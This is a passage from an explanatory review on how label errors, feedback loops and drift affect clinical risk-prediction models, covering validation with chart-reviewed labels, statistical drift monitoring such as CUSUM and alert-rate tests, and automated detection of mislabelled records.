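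Nagaraj and colleagues simulated label errors in clinical data, then measured each model's error rate against the corrupted labels (the apparent rate) and the original ones (the true rate). In the lung cancer data, as the share of missed cases rose from 5% to 40%, the apparent error rate fell from 32.2% to 30.0% while the true rate rose from 31.7% to 43.0%. The SUPPORT data followed the same pattern. In the other three datasets, the apparent rate rose by 2.5 to 7 percentage points, while the true rate rose by 14 to 17. These rates were measured on the training records, so the gap between them could differ on new records with the same fault.

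Errors in a model's inputs can escape validation in a similar way. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* examined a stroke risk score for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The score's overall performance did not suffer despite substantial errors in the recorded inputs. However, the researchers warn that such errors can change the actual risk of patients with a given score, and doctors rely on that risk figure.

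### How the AUC stayed stable while false alarms rose

A team that looks only at the AUC can miss the shift even when the test labels are correct. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, the test patients had correct labels, and the AUC of a logistic regression model remained stable over 50 updates while its false positive rate (FPR) kept rising from 20%.

They explain this with a chart of artificial patients, in which each dot is one patient. Most survivors are at the lower left, most deaths are at the upper right, and the two groups overlap in the middle. The model separates the groups with a straight line and flags everyone on the upper-right side. A patient's score depends on which side of the line the dot is on and how far it is from the line.

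Some survivors are on the alert side of the line, where they count as false alarms. When these false alarms come true, the records list the patients as deaths, so the deaths appear to extend further into the survivors' cloud. The next model moves the line towards the lower left. If the line moves without turning, every dot's position relative to it changes by the same amount, so the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same. But more survivors are now on the alert side, so the FPR is higher.

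A threshold with an FPR of 20% still exists, but the team cannot find it because the labels have changed. Adam and colleagues also found that calibration worsened after the updates, and they recommend using the FPR rather than the AUC to detect the loop.

The false positive rate (FPR) works for this purpose only when it is measured on patients whose labels the model has not affected. In the hospital's own records, a false alarm that leads to a positive label counts as a correct alert, so the measured FPR is too low, and the positive predictive value and sensitivity are too high.

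### Changes for individual patients

Two versions of a model can perform equally well on average and still disagree about many patients. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, fitted each of several models 100 times and compared the predictions for each patient. They used simulated patients and a dataset on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. Their "decision flip rate" is the share of pairs of fitted models that disagree about whether a patient's predicted risk is above the threshold. If 10 of the 100 models flag a patient, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, a flip rate of about 18%.

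When trained on 5,000 simulated patients, every type of model had an average accuracy of 74.0% or 74.1%. But the neural networks' predicted risks for individual patients were much less consistent than those from logistic regression, particularly near decision thresholds. Neural networks start from random values and process the records in random order. Changing only this randomness, with the same training data, could alter a patient's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new training set.

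Some patients can therefore gain or lose an alert after retraining even if every label is correct. Random differences between versions should move some patients above the threshold and others below it, so changes in only one direction suggest another cause. In the worked example, 100 of 1,000 patients lose their alerts and nobody gains one. This pattern does not prove that the labels are wrong, because a real change in the patients could also move alerts in one direction.

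#### Predictions that flip after retraining

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied flips over a series of updates. Their data came from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weekly observations from glucose sensors. The model predicted which weeks would include more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four update strategies:

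- retraining on all past batches
- retraining on the latest batch only
- retraining on a random sample of past records, about the size of one batch
- leaving the first model unchanged

Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one model version to the next. At 7%, a clinic with 1,000 predictions could have 35 new alerts and 35 lost ones, with no change in the total number of alerts. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions. Retraining on a random sample gave less consistent predictions, although its average AUC was almost the same (0.64 to 0.65 for both).

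Bilionis and colleagues counted a participant as unstable if more than 20% of their predictions flipped. This applied to 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones, and to 4.2% of older participants and 1.3% of younger ones. The AUC did not always reflect these differences, but they are small. An AUC of 0.65 also indicates a weak model, which may have many patients close to its threshold, and some flips will have corrected earlier mistakes.

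#### A better update that missed more untested patients

Siddappa and colleagues found a much larger change in a single group. They simulated two updates to a model that predicts, three hours after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether the hospital will admit them. One update retrained the model on its existing inputs, and the other also added laboratory results for patients who had them. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores.

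The model updated with laboratory data looked better by the usual measures. Its AUC rose from 0.767 to 0.802, and it flagged 38.4% of all admitted patients, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining, or about 38 instead of 167 of the 889 such patients in a typical test set. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before repeating the test on 100,000 visits to a second hospital, where the model updated with laboratory data flagged 4.9% of these patients, compared with 22.6% after ordinary retraining.

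Checking the AUC and calibration separately for patients without laboratory results would not have exposed the problem. Within that group, the AUC was nearly the same after either update (0.729 and 0.733), and calibration was better with the laboratory data. The average prediction with that data was 26.7%, closer to the actual admission rate of 22.7% than the 33.9% predicted after ordinary retraining. These patients lost their alerts because patients with test results moved above them in the risk ranking. Much of the effect came from the model learning that untested patients are usually at lower risk.

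A separate threshold for patients without laboratory results raised the share of them flagged to 18.7%, while the share flagged among all admitted patients fell only slightly, to 38.1%. The group average still hid a lower share among Black patients without results, at 11.7% compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining. The study used past records, so it shows missed alerts but not whether they harmed patients. Admission is also partly a doctor's decision, and doctors may order tests because they already expect to admit someone.

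Neither Bilionis and colleagues nor Siddappa and colleagues tested label errors. Their results show that an update can change who gets alerts with little or no sign of it in the average figures, but not how often wrong labels cause such changes.

### What validation can establish with confirmed labels

Validation is much more informative if clinicians confirm the labels independently of the recorded outcome and the model's score. Suppose they review the full charts of the 1,000 patients in the worked example and identify every true case. They find 100 cases, but the candidate predicted only 70. Chance would typically account for a difference of about 10, so the team has good evidence that the candidate underestimates risk. The review also puts the candidate's sensitivity at 38%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It still gives 38% when staff miss mostly low-risk cases,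 even though the hospital's own records then suggest 61%.

The same review is less conclusive about small groups. Among the 100 patients with a true risk of 22%, clinicians find 22 cases and the candidate predicted about 15. This gap could easily be due to chance, so the team would need several hundred such patients to be confident that the candidate is wrong about them. A later section explains how to build a chart-reviewed reference set, a collection of confirmed cases that developers keep out of training.

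Clinicians' judgements can also be uncertain. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) reports that accounting for the confidence of labels in several medical image datasets significantly changed which models ranked best. The researchers object to the usual practice of settling disagreements by majority vote, because a 3–2 decision then counts as much as a unanimous one. When a candidate and the current model perform almost equally well, the choice may depend on how the team handles doubtful cases. Chart review also cannot find a disease that nobody tested for if it left no other trace in the record.

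Confirmed labels also cannot show what would have happened without an alert. To estimate that, the hospital needs comparable patients whose clinicians saw no alert, for instance from a silent trial. According to *AI as an intervention* (2025), finding out whether the alerts improve patients' health ideally requires a randomised trial, which measures outcomes rather than the accuracy of the predictions.

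## Monitoring a deployed model for drift

Validation tests a model before a hospital adopts it, and monitoring continues the testing while clinicians use it. According to Guan and colleagues, most monitoring methods compare a recent period with a reference period and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a set limit.

A hospital can track the model's inputs, outputs, recorded labels or performance. If staff start recording outcomes wrongly, the labels change immediately, but the outputs change only after retraining and the inputs may not change at all. Performance is the hardest to interpret, because the hospital calculates it from the same faulty labels.

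### Inputs

Input monitoring needs no labels, so it can begin as soon as patients arrive. One common method is a two-sample test, which asks whether two groups of patients could plausibly come from the same population. A version called maximum mean discrepancy starts with a formula that scores how alike two patients are, from 1 for identical records to almost 0 for very different ones. The team then calculates:

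difference = average similarity within the reference group + average similarity within the recent group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The difference is zero if all three averages are 0.60, and 0.20 if the average between the groups drops to 0.50 while the other two stay the same. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the team can shuffle the patients between the two groups many times and recalculate it each time. If only 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

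None of these steps uses the recent patients' labels. If staff begin to record 30% of true cases as negative while similar patients keep arriving with similar test results, the difference stays near zero however long this continues. An input monitor can help only if the cause of the wrong labels also changes the inputs. For example, if doctors order fewer tests, the model receives fewer results and the hospital misses diagnoses that depend on those tests.

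#### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers replayed the records, which ran from 2010 to August 2020, as if a model had been in use. The model, a neural network with 91 inputs, predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Labels for such outcomes arrive late, so the researchers wanted a method they could use before the labels arrived.

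The study ran each patient's record through a neural network trained to predict the outcome, then applied the two-sample test to the network's outputs instead of directly to the 91 inputs. A change in the inputs could therefore cause an alarm only if it altered those outputs.

The test detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from nursing homes and others. It found no shift after two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test in 2015, although the CHARTwatch team had to rescale its data after a similar switch. At another hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered D-dimer and BNP, blood tests that help diagnose blood clots and heart failure respectively. With these shifts, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

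The length of the comparison period affected whether the researchers detected a shift. They found none when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, but a 14-day rolling window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to trigger retraining, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that retraining on alarms raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with an unchanged model. This figure is hard to believe because the model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they describe, and no AUC can exceed 1.

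In one study, retraining on the previous 60 days of records gave the best results. If a hospital using such a short window began to mislabel cases, it would soon be retraining only on faulty labels. A change in its patients that had nothing to do with the mislabelling could trigger that retraining.

### Outputs

The simplest output to monitor is the alert rate, the share of patients whom the model flags. Suppose a model has long flagged 12% of patients, and the rate falls to 11% in the latest batch of 2,000. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is:

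√(0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000) = 0.0073, or 0.73 percentage points

The fall of one percentage point is therefore 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall at least this large in about one batch in 12, so the team has little reason to act. If the rate stays at 11% over four batches, the standard error for all 8,000 patients is half as large, and the fall is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a fall that large less than one time in 300. By then, the model has sent about 80 fewer alerts than it would have at the old rate.

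Wrong labels cannot change the alert rate until the hospital retrains the model. The size of the effect then varies. In the validation example, the candidate model flagged half as many patients as the current one, which would be obvious in a single batch, but a fall of one percentage point is easy to miss.

The hospital can detect a small change much sooner if it keeps the previous version running in the background and scores the same patients with both versions, because differences between batches of patients then don't affect the comparison. Suppose both versions score 2,000 patients, and 20 patients lose their alerts while nobody gains one. If gains and losses were equally likely, all 20 changes would go in the same direction only about one time in 500,000.

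If alerts fall at one hospital site and rise at another, the overall rate may not change. A system that always flags the top 20% of patients has a constant alert rate by design. The team therefore needs separate alert rates for each site and patient group, even though smaller groups take longer to give a clear result. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study of surgical models, monitored and updated its models for the patient population as a whole and describes this as current practice.

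### Recorded labels

The recorded outcome rate can reveal a new fault before any retraining. In the worked example, a batch of 2,000 patients should contain about 200 cases, but staff record only 140. The standard error is about 13 cases, so the shortfall is 4.5 standard errors. The hospital could raise an alarm after the first faulty batch, before any patient has lost an alert.

Smaller faults take much longer to detect. If staff miss 5% of cases instead of 30%, the expected count falls from 200 to 190, a drop of less than one standard error. The team would need about 16 batches before the shortfall reached three standard errors.

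The coding mix, meaning the share of positive labels that comes from each code, can change even when the total does not. Suppose three codes usually supply 100, 60 and 40 of the 200 sepsis labels in a batch. In a new batch, they supply 70, 90 and 40. A chi-squared test takes the difference between the observed and expected count for each code, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

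30²/100 + 30²/60 + 0²/40 = 24

With three codes, chance alone gives a total above 6 in about 5% of batches, so a total of 24 is strong evidence that something has changed. Staff may have started using a different code for the same patients, or the hospital may have adopted a new definition. If one code splits into several and the developer's list omits some of them, the count for the old code drops to zero.

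These checks detect changes in recording, so they miss errors present from the start. The German hospitals failed to code about two thirds of severe sepsis cases. If that share never changed, neither the outcome rate nor the coding mix would trigger an alarm. A slow change can also go unnoticed if the team compares each batch only with the one before it. Comparing every batch with the same reference period lets the team see small changes as they add up.

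A change in the labels may also reflect a real change in patients' health. The team can check this against evidence that does not depend on the diagnosis codes, such as laboratory results or treatments. In the US maternity data, for example, use of the anaemia code tripled in the fastest-growing hospitals while transfusions rose only slightly. For labels that depend on a test, the team should also track the share of patients tested.

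### Performance

A model's calibration often changes more than its ranking of patients. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 studies of clinical models over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, but ranking worsened in only three of the 12 that measured ranking. The review covered only studies that tried to correct for change, so it probably overstates how common deterioration is.

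A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small but persistent errors in calibration by adding them up. To detect predictions that are too high, the team does the following for each patient:

1. Subtract the recorded outcome (1 or 0) from the predicted risk.
2. Subtract a small allowance, so that trivial errors do not accumulate.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
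4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a set limit.

Before the allowance is applied, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.2 to the total if they stay well and subtracts 0.8 if they deteriorate. These amounts cancel out over many patients if the model is well calibrated. A second chart with the signs reversed detects predictions that are too low.

In the worked example, the original model predicts an average risk of 10%, but staff record outcomes for only 7% of patients. With an allowance of 0.01, each patient adds an average of 0.02 to the total. If the limit is 40, the alarm comes after about 2,000 patients.

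The model is right and the records are wrong, but the alarm makes the model appear to overestimate risk. If the hospital responds by retraining on the new records alone, the predictions also fall to an average of 7%. The monitoring chart then stops rising, and the update appears to have worked. After an alarm, the hospital should therefore check the labels, ideally by reviewing patient charts, before retraining the model.

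Automatic updating leaves no time for this check. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would survive for 28 days. After every 500 new patients, the system measured calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a threshold. The updated models always outperformed the original ones.

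Survival is a more reliable label than a sepsis code. If the hospital in the worked example used the same window, the gap between predictions and records would be 0.75 percentage points after the first 500 faulty records and 3 points after 2,000, and the system would then correct a model that had nothing wrong with it.

#### Two live models at Vanderbilt

Results from live systems can be just as ambiguous. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For a model that predicts readmission within 30 days, they divided recorded readmissions by predicted readmissions for each month from January 2018 to March 2022. The ratio varied without a clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall in the last year.

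A lower ratio could mean that the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model had become less well calibrated. The ratio could also fall if more patients were readmitted to other hospitals, even if the total number of readmissions stayed the same, because the hospital's data might miss those patients.

The second model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who had the outcome. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136, after the hospital had started using the model for a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it was only 22. Monitoring only the overall figure would have suggested that the model had failed.

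### Delay and false alarms

A strict limit produces few false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. The table applies three rules to the alert rate in batches of 2,000 patients, where the normal rate is 12%. The CUSUM adds up how many standard errors each batch is below 12%, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 per batch, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.

| Rule for an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall to 11% |
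|---|---|---|
| One batch is 2 standard errors low | 44 batches | 4 batches |
| One batch is 3 standard errors low | 740 batches | 22 batches |
| CUSUM | about 340 batches | about 5 batches |

The CUSUM is almost as fast as the first rule and gives far fewer false alarms, because it combines evidence from several batches. Its advantage is smaller when the change is large, since a single batch is then enough to detect it.

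False alarms become more common as the team adds charts. With 20 independent charts and the first rule, the team would get a false alarm about once every two batches. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking real alarms seriously.

Guo and colleagues found no agreement on how large a change counts as deterioration. The right threshold depends on the harm from a late alarm, the work needed to investigate a false one and the number of patients. Davis and colleagues point out that small hospitals may be unable to distinguish drift from chance, and suggest that hospitals could pool their data. They also note that clinicians may notice a tool is failing before monitoring detects it.

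### Three models at two German hospitals

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) allows a comparison of alert rates, labels and performance over several years. The study followed models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis across about 190,000 stays at a community hospital and about 181,000 at a specialist heart and diabetes centre. Researchers from the software company Dedalus and the heart centre trained the models on earlier years and tested them, without retraining, on records up to 2021.

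The AUC did not change significantly between years for any model at either hospital, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital. The table shows that hospital's results for 2018 and 2021.

| | Kidney injury | Delirium | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | 14.6% → 17.6% | 2.2% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 1.7% |
| Alert rate | 22.4% → 26.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% | 11.9% → 17.2% |
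| AUC | 0.905 → 0.907 | 0.976 → 0.962 | 0.963 → 0.956 |
| Calibration | Stable | Shifted | Shifted |

At the heart centre, calibration shifted slightly for sepsis and there was no evident shift for the other two conditions.

The researchers suspect that the labels explain the difference between conditions. They identified delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which can change with coding policy, but identified kidney injury from standard criteria based largely on laboratory results. To test whether kidney injury looked stable only because it was more common and had more data, they reduced its rate and the number of records. Calibration for kidney injury remained stable, which makes the label explanation more plausible but does not prove it, because nobody checked the codes against patients' charts.

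Alerts at the community hospital rose for all three conditions, starting before the pandemic. The researchers link the rise to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. The new labels cannot explain it, because the models were not updated and did not use them. Alert rates at the heart centre were stable.

In a clearer example of changing labels, the heart centre's recorded rate of delirium was much lower in the early years and rose as staff made extensive efforts to recognise and treat the condition. The researchers attributed the low early rates to mislabelling and excluded all stays from before 2017. A monitor of the recorded outcome rate is designed to detect this kind of change.

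The researchers also calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, and found no significant change at the thresholds of interest. They concluded that the calibration shifts had not made the models less useful. That conclusion also depends on the codes, because the researchers used them to determine which alerts were correct.

### A test for error amplification

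If false alarms turn into positive labels, the model's measured sensitivity rises, because every patient with such a label is one the model flagged. Adam and colleagues (2020) propose comparing measured sensitivity before and after deployment with a t-test:

t = (sensitivity after − sensitivity before) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive labels before and after deployment, and s is the standard deviation of a single result (flagged or not), pooled across the two periods. A value of t above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

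Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 true cases and 90 of 900 other patients. If half of the 90 false alarms become positive labels, the records show 145 cases, 105 of them flagged. Measured sensitivity rises from 60% to 72%, and the t-statistic for the increase is just over 2. If only a tenth of the false alarms become positive labels, measured sensitivity rises to 63% and the t-statistic is about 0.5. The hospital would then need about 16,000 patients before deployment and 16,000 after it to reach the same level of evidence.

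Adam and colleagues tried the test on intensive care records with simulated feedback. They shuffled the records to remove data drift and kept the alert threshold fixed. The table shows how many new records the test needed to detect the feedback loop, and the actual false positive rate (FPR) at that point.

| Initial FPR | Original training records | New records needed | FPR at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
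| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

With 1,000 original records, the test detected the loop before the false positive rate had risen noticeably. With only 100, the test needed no more than 40 new records to detect the loop, but the false positive rate had at least doubled by then.

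The smallest sample sizes are not a realistic guide for a hospital. Mortality in the data was about 10%, so a set of 20 new records would contain about two deaths, plus perhaps four false alarms mislabelled as deaths. A t-test is unreliable with so few cases.

The test can also miss a loop if correct alerts prevent some outcomes, because preventing them lowers measured sensitivity. In the earlier case where 5% of false alarms become positive labels and alerts prevent 10% of the outcomes they correctly predict, measured sensitivity would be 59%, so the test would find almost no change.

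A positive result does not prove a feedback loop exists. In an earlier example, staff missed more cases among lower-risk patients, and the current model's measured sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% without any feedback. The labels needed checking in that case too, so the alarm would still have been useful.

### Monitoring when alerts change outcomes

If clinicians act on a model's alerts and prevent the predicted outcomes, an accurate model appears to overestimate risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking calibration only in patients who received standard care, because they had no extra treatment that could change their outcomes. Most of these patients have low predicted risks, so the model's AUC or overall error rate in this group would not represent its performance across the whole ward.

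Calibration can still be valid in this group if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Clinicians often break this condition because they notice things that are not in the model's inputs. The method can still detect a change if the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Feng and colleagues use a form of CUSUM chart. To set its limit, they simulate outcomes many times, assuming calibration has not changed, and draw a chart for each simulation. For a false alarm rate of 10%, they choose a limit that 10% of the simulated charts cross during the monitoring period. In tests, the method gave too many false alarms when it had few patients to establish the starting calibration, but with more patients the rate was close to 10%.

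In another simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Because clinicians relied on the model this heavily, few high-risk patients remained in the monitored group, so alarms came much later when the change in risk was largest among those patients.

Retraining also delayed alarms. After a large simulated change, the median alarm came 80 patients later than it did for a fixed model. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the simulations raised an alarm, because retraining often restored calibration first. This is a good result when the labels are correct, but when they are wrong, retraining could fit the model to the errors before the chart reaches its limit.

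Feng and colleagues then applied the method to past records from 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They set the false alarm rate at 20% and, starting in December 2019, monitored a version that they did not retrain. The alarm came in late 2020, but the change appeared from the chart to have started in May. Possible causes included new practices for anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic. A second version, which they retrained after every ten patients, raised no alarm. They used 40% of the records for retraining and the other 60% for monitoring, so the model was never tested on records it had learned from.

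#### Weighting and randomisation

Another approach is to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Suppose a readmission model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 30% would be readmitted without a follow-up appointment. Clinicians arrange appointments for 800 of them, chosen at random, which halves their risk. The hospital then records 120 readmissions among those 800 and 60 among the other 200, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 18% instead of 30%.

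To correct this, the team gives each of the 200 patients without an appointment a weight of 5, because they make up a fifth of the 1,000 flagged patients. The 60 readmissions then count as 300, or 30% of the flagged group. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 32 readmissions, compared with 14 if nobody had received an appointment. If clinicians arrange appointments for almost every flagged patient, the weights become very large and the estimate is of little use.

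Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used simulations of a readmission model to compare six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three targets with one of two sources of data. The targets were overall predictive values, predictive values within patient groups, and whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group. The data came either from clinicians' ordinary decisions or from patients assigned to follow-up at random, with higher odds for the option the model favoured.

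An uncorrected chart detected change fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the model's effect on treatment had already lowered the apparent predictive value. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the corrected methods, the check for overly extreme risks was consistently the best at detecting change, and it needed no weights.

Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were less common under ordinary care, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them. For this model, Feng and colleagues considered it reasonable to run the check for extreme risks on ordinary data, so the hospital would not have to randomise anyone. The check still requires records of everything that influences both the treatment decision and the outcome.

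These corrections deal with the effect of treatment and assume that the hospital records each outcome correctly. Feng and colleagues also note, but did not simulate, that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient whom the model previously scored as high risk. In that case the record is accurate, but the model helped cause the outcome that the hospital uses to test it.

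## Checking and repairing labels before retraining

If monitoring suggests that the labels have changed, the hospital needs to know how many are wrong before it retrains the model. The most direct way to find out is to have clinicians read a sample of charts.

### Reviewing a sample of charts

In the worked example, a new batch of 2,000 patients contains 200 cases. Staff record 140 of them, with no false positives. The other 60 are among the 1,860 patients recorded as negative, so about 3.2% of the negative labels are wrong. If clinicians review 300 of these patients' charts, chosen at random, they should find about ten missed cases.

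The number of missed cases the clinicians find could easily range from 4 to 16 by chance. If they find ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong negatives runs from 1.8% to 6.0%. That means 34 to 112 missed cases in the whole batch, so the share of true cases that staff miss (ρ1) could be anywhere from about 20% to 44%. If 300 reviews turn up no missed cases, the upper limit for the share of wrong negatives is about 3/300, or 1%, so ρ1 could still be as high as 12%. The team also has to review some recorded positives, because reviewing negatives cannot reveal false positives.

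Clinicians can find more errors with the same effort if they concentrate on patients with high scores. The table uses the same patient mix as the validation example, scaled up to 2,000 patients.

| True risk | Recorded negatives | Missed cases among them | Share of negatives that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,544 | 24 | 1.6% |
| 22% | 169 | 13 | 7.8% |
| 38% | 147 | 23 | 15.5% |

The 300 recorded negatives with the highest scores contain about 35 missed cases, compared with ten in a random sample. But clinicians who review only those charts cannot estimate the total number of missed cases, because they see no charts from the low-risk group. If they review 100 charts from each risk group, they find about 25 missed cases and can estimate the total by weighting. Each missed case found in the low-risk group counts as about 15, because the clinicians reviewed only 100 of its 1,544 charts.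 These large weights make the estimate slightly less precise than one from a random sample, with a standard error of about 19 missed cases instead of 17. Sampling by score is therefore a good way to find errors to correct, but it does not necessarily give a better estimate of how common they are.

The scores should come from a model that has not learned from the suspect labels. In the two-site example, a model fitted to the new records gives a score of only 0.088 to south-site patients whose true risk is 0.22, so clinicians who start with the highest scores would reach these patients late or not at all.

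*Detecting Miscoded Diabetes Diagnosis Codes in Electronic Health Records for Quality Improvement* tested a similar search on real records. At each of two facilities, the researchers sampled 32 patients for whom a model's high-confidence prediction differed from the recorded diagnosis. At least three physicians judged each case in a blinded review, and the panel agreed with the model's prediction in 52 of the 64 cases. The panel was confident in 39 cases and agreed with the prediction in 37 of them. It agreed in 15 of the other 25, where the records usually held too little evidence.

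When a model disagrees with a label, clinicians should still review the case before anyone changes the label. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, experts re-examined diabetic eye screening images where a model disagreed with the human label. They found that 560 of 880 positive labels were wrong, but only 140 of 2,710 negative ones. Automatically adopting the model's answers would have corrected 700 labels and corrupted 2,890.

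### Building a chart-reviewed reference set

Once clinicians have confirmed some labels, the hospital can keep those cases out of training and use them to test later versions of the model. A team could build such a chart-reviewed reference set as follows:

1. Write down what counts as the outcome, including the time window and the evidence required.
2. Choose patients at random, or at a known rate from each risk group so that the results can be weighted.
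3. Give reviewers the full chart, but hide the recorded label and the model's score.
4. Have two clinicians judge each chart separately, and a third if they disagree.
5. Record how confident the reviewers were, and allow "unclear" as an answer.

*Machine Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence Using Counterfactual Explanations*, a study of posture measurements, followed a similar procedure for labels that software had flagged. Two experts judged each case without seeing the original label, and a third decided if they disagreed. A team without a third reviewer may have to leave some labels unresolved. In *Use of Noisy Labels as Weak Learners to Identify Incompletely Ascertainable Outcomes*, which looked for breathing problems caused by opioids, one visit stayed "unknown" because two reviewers disagreed and nobody was available to break the tie. The investigators later classified it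 as a case.

The set has to be large because the outcome is uncommon. A random sample of 1,000 charts, as in the validation example, contains only about 100 true cases. If two clinicians each spend 15 minutes on every chart, the review takes 500 clinician-hours.

Reviewing only the charts where the model and the label disagree saves time and is reasonable for repairing training data, but it biases a reference set. Every correction changes a label to match the model, so the model's measured accuracy can only rise, and cases that both the model and the staff got wrong are never reviewed.

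A set of reviewed charts goes out of date. A hospital could review 250 new charts each quarter and drop the oldest 250, so that the set always has 1,000 charts from the past year. Reviewers could relabel a few old charts without seeing their earlier answers, to check whether their standards have changed. If the definition of the outcome changes, as it did for sepsis, they need to relabel the whole set. The team should also record which patients triggered an alert, because the alert may have changed their outcomes.

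#### When reviewers disagree

Because missed cases are rare among recorded negatives, even a careful reviewer can distort the estimate of how many there are. Suppose a random sample of 300 negatives contains 10 missed cases, and a reviewer finds them all but also mistakes 2% of the non-cases for cases. Those mistakes add about 6 false cases, raising the estimate from 10 to about 16. If three reviewers each made mistakes at this rate independently, a majority vote would reduce the expected number of false cases from about 6 to about 0.3.

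*Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* shows the value of independent judgements in a simulation with breast cancer data, in which two sources each had a 15% error rate. The sources agreed on 75.4% of the 569 cases, and only 3.0% of the agreed labels were wrong. Clinicians reading the same ambiguous note may well make the same mistake, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

Simple agreement rates can also be misleading. Two reviewers who each marked a random 3% of charts as positive would agree on 94% of them, almost always because both had said no. The team should also report how often the reviewers agreed on the charts that at least one of them marked positive.

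Finally, the chart may be wrong. *Addressing label noise for electronic health records* (Yang, Triendl and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which three US healthcare organisations asked 136,815 patients to read their own notes. Of the 29,656 who replied, one in five reported a mistake, and patients considered 40% of these mistakes serious. People who had spotted an error may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

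### Finding suspect labels automatically

Reviewing every chart is impractical, so researchers have developed software that searches for wrong labels. A popular method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, released as a free package called cleanlab. For a yes-or-no outcome, it works like this:

1. Divide the records into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and predict the fifth, then repeat until every patient has a prediction from a model that did not learn from that patient's label.
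2. Calculate the average predicted probability of a positive among records labelled positive. This is the threshold for "confidently positive". Do the same for negatives.
3. Compare each record with both thresholds. If it passes both, choose the class with the higher probability.
4. Count the records whose label differs from the confident class, and use the counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong.
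5. Remove the suspect records, retrain the model, and give the remaining records in each class more weight to make up for those removed.

The method assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, which means staff miss the same share of cases among all kinds of patients. The German sepsis codes violate this assumption.

Confident learning also has trouble with outcomes that nobody can predict reliably. Suppose a team applies it to the batch of 2,000, using a model that has learned the recorded rates perfectly. The model predicts risks of 3.5%, 15.4% and 26.6% in the three groups. The threshold for "confidently positive" is 14.9%, so the method flags all 316 recorded negatives in the two higher-risk groups as missed cases, although only 36 of them are. The threshold for "confidently negative" is a 93.6% chance of staying well. Low-risk patients have a predicted chance of 96.5%,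 so the method also flags the 56 whom staff recorded as deteriorating. Those 56 labels are all correct, which means that only about 10% of the 372 flags are right.

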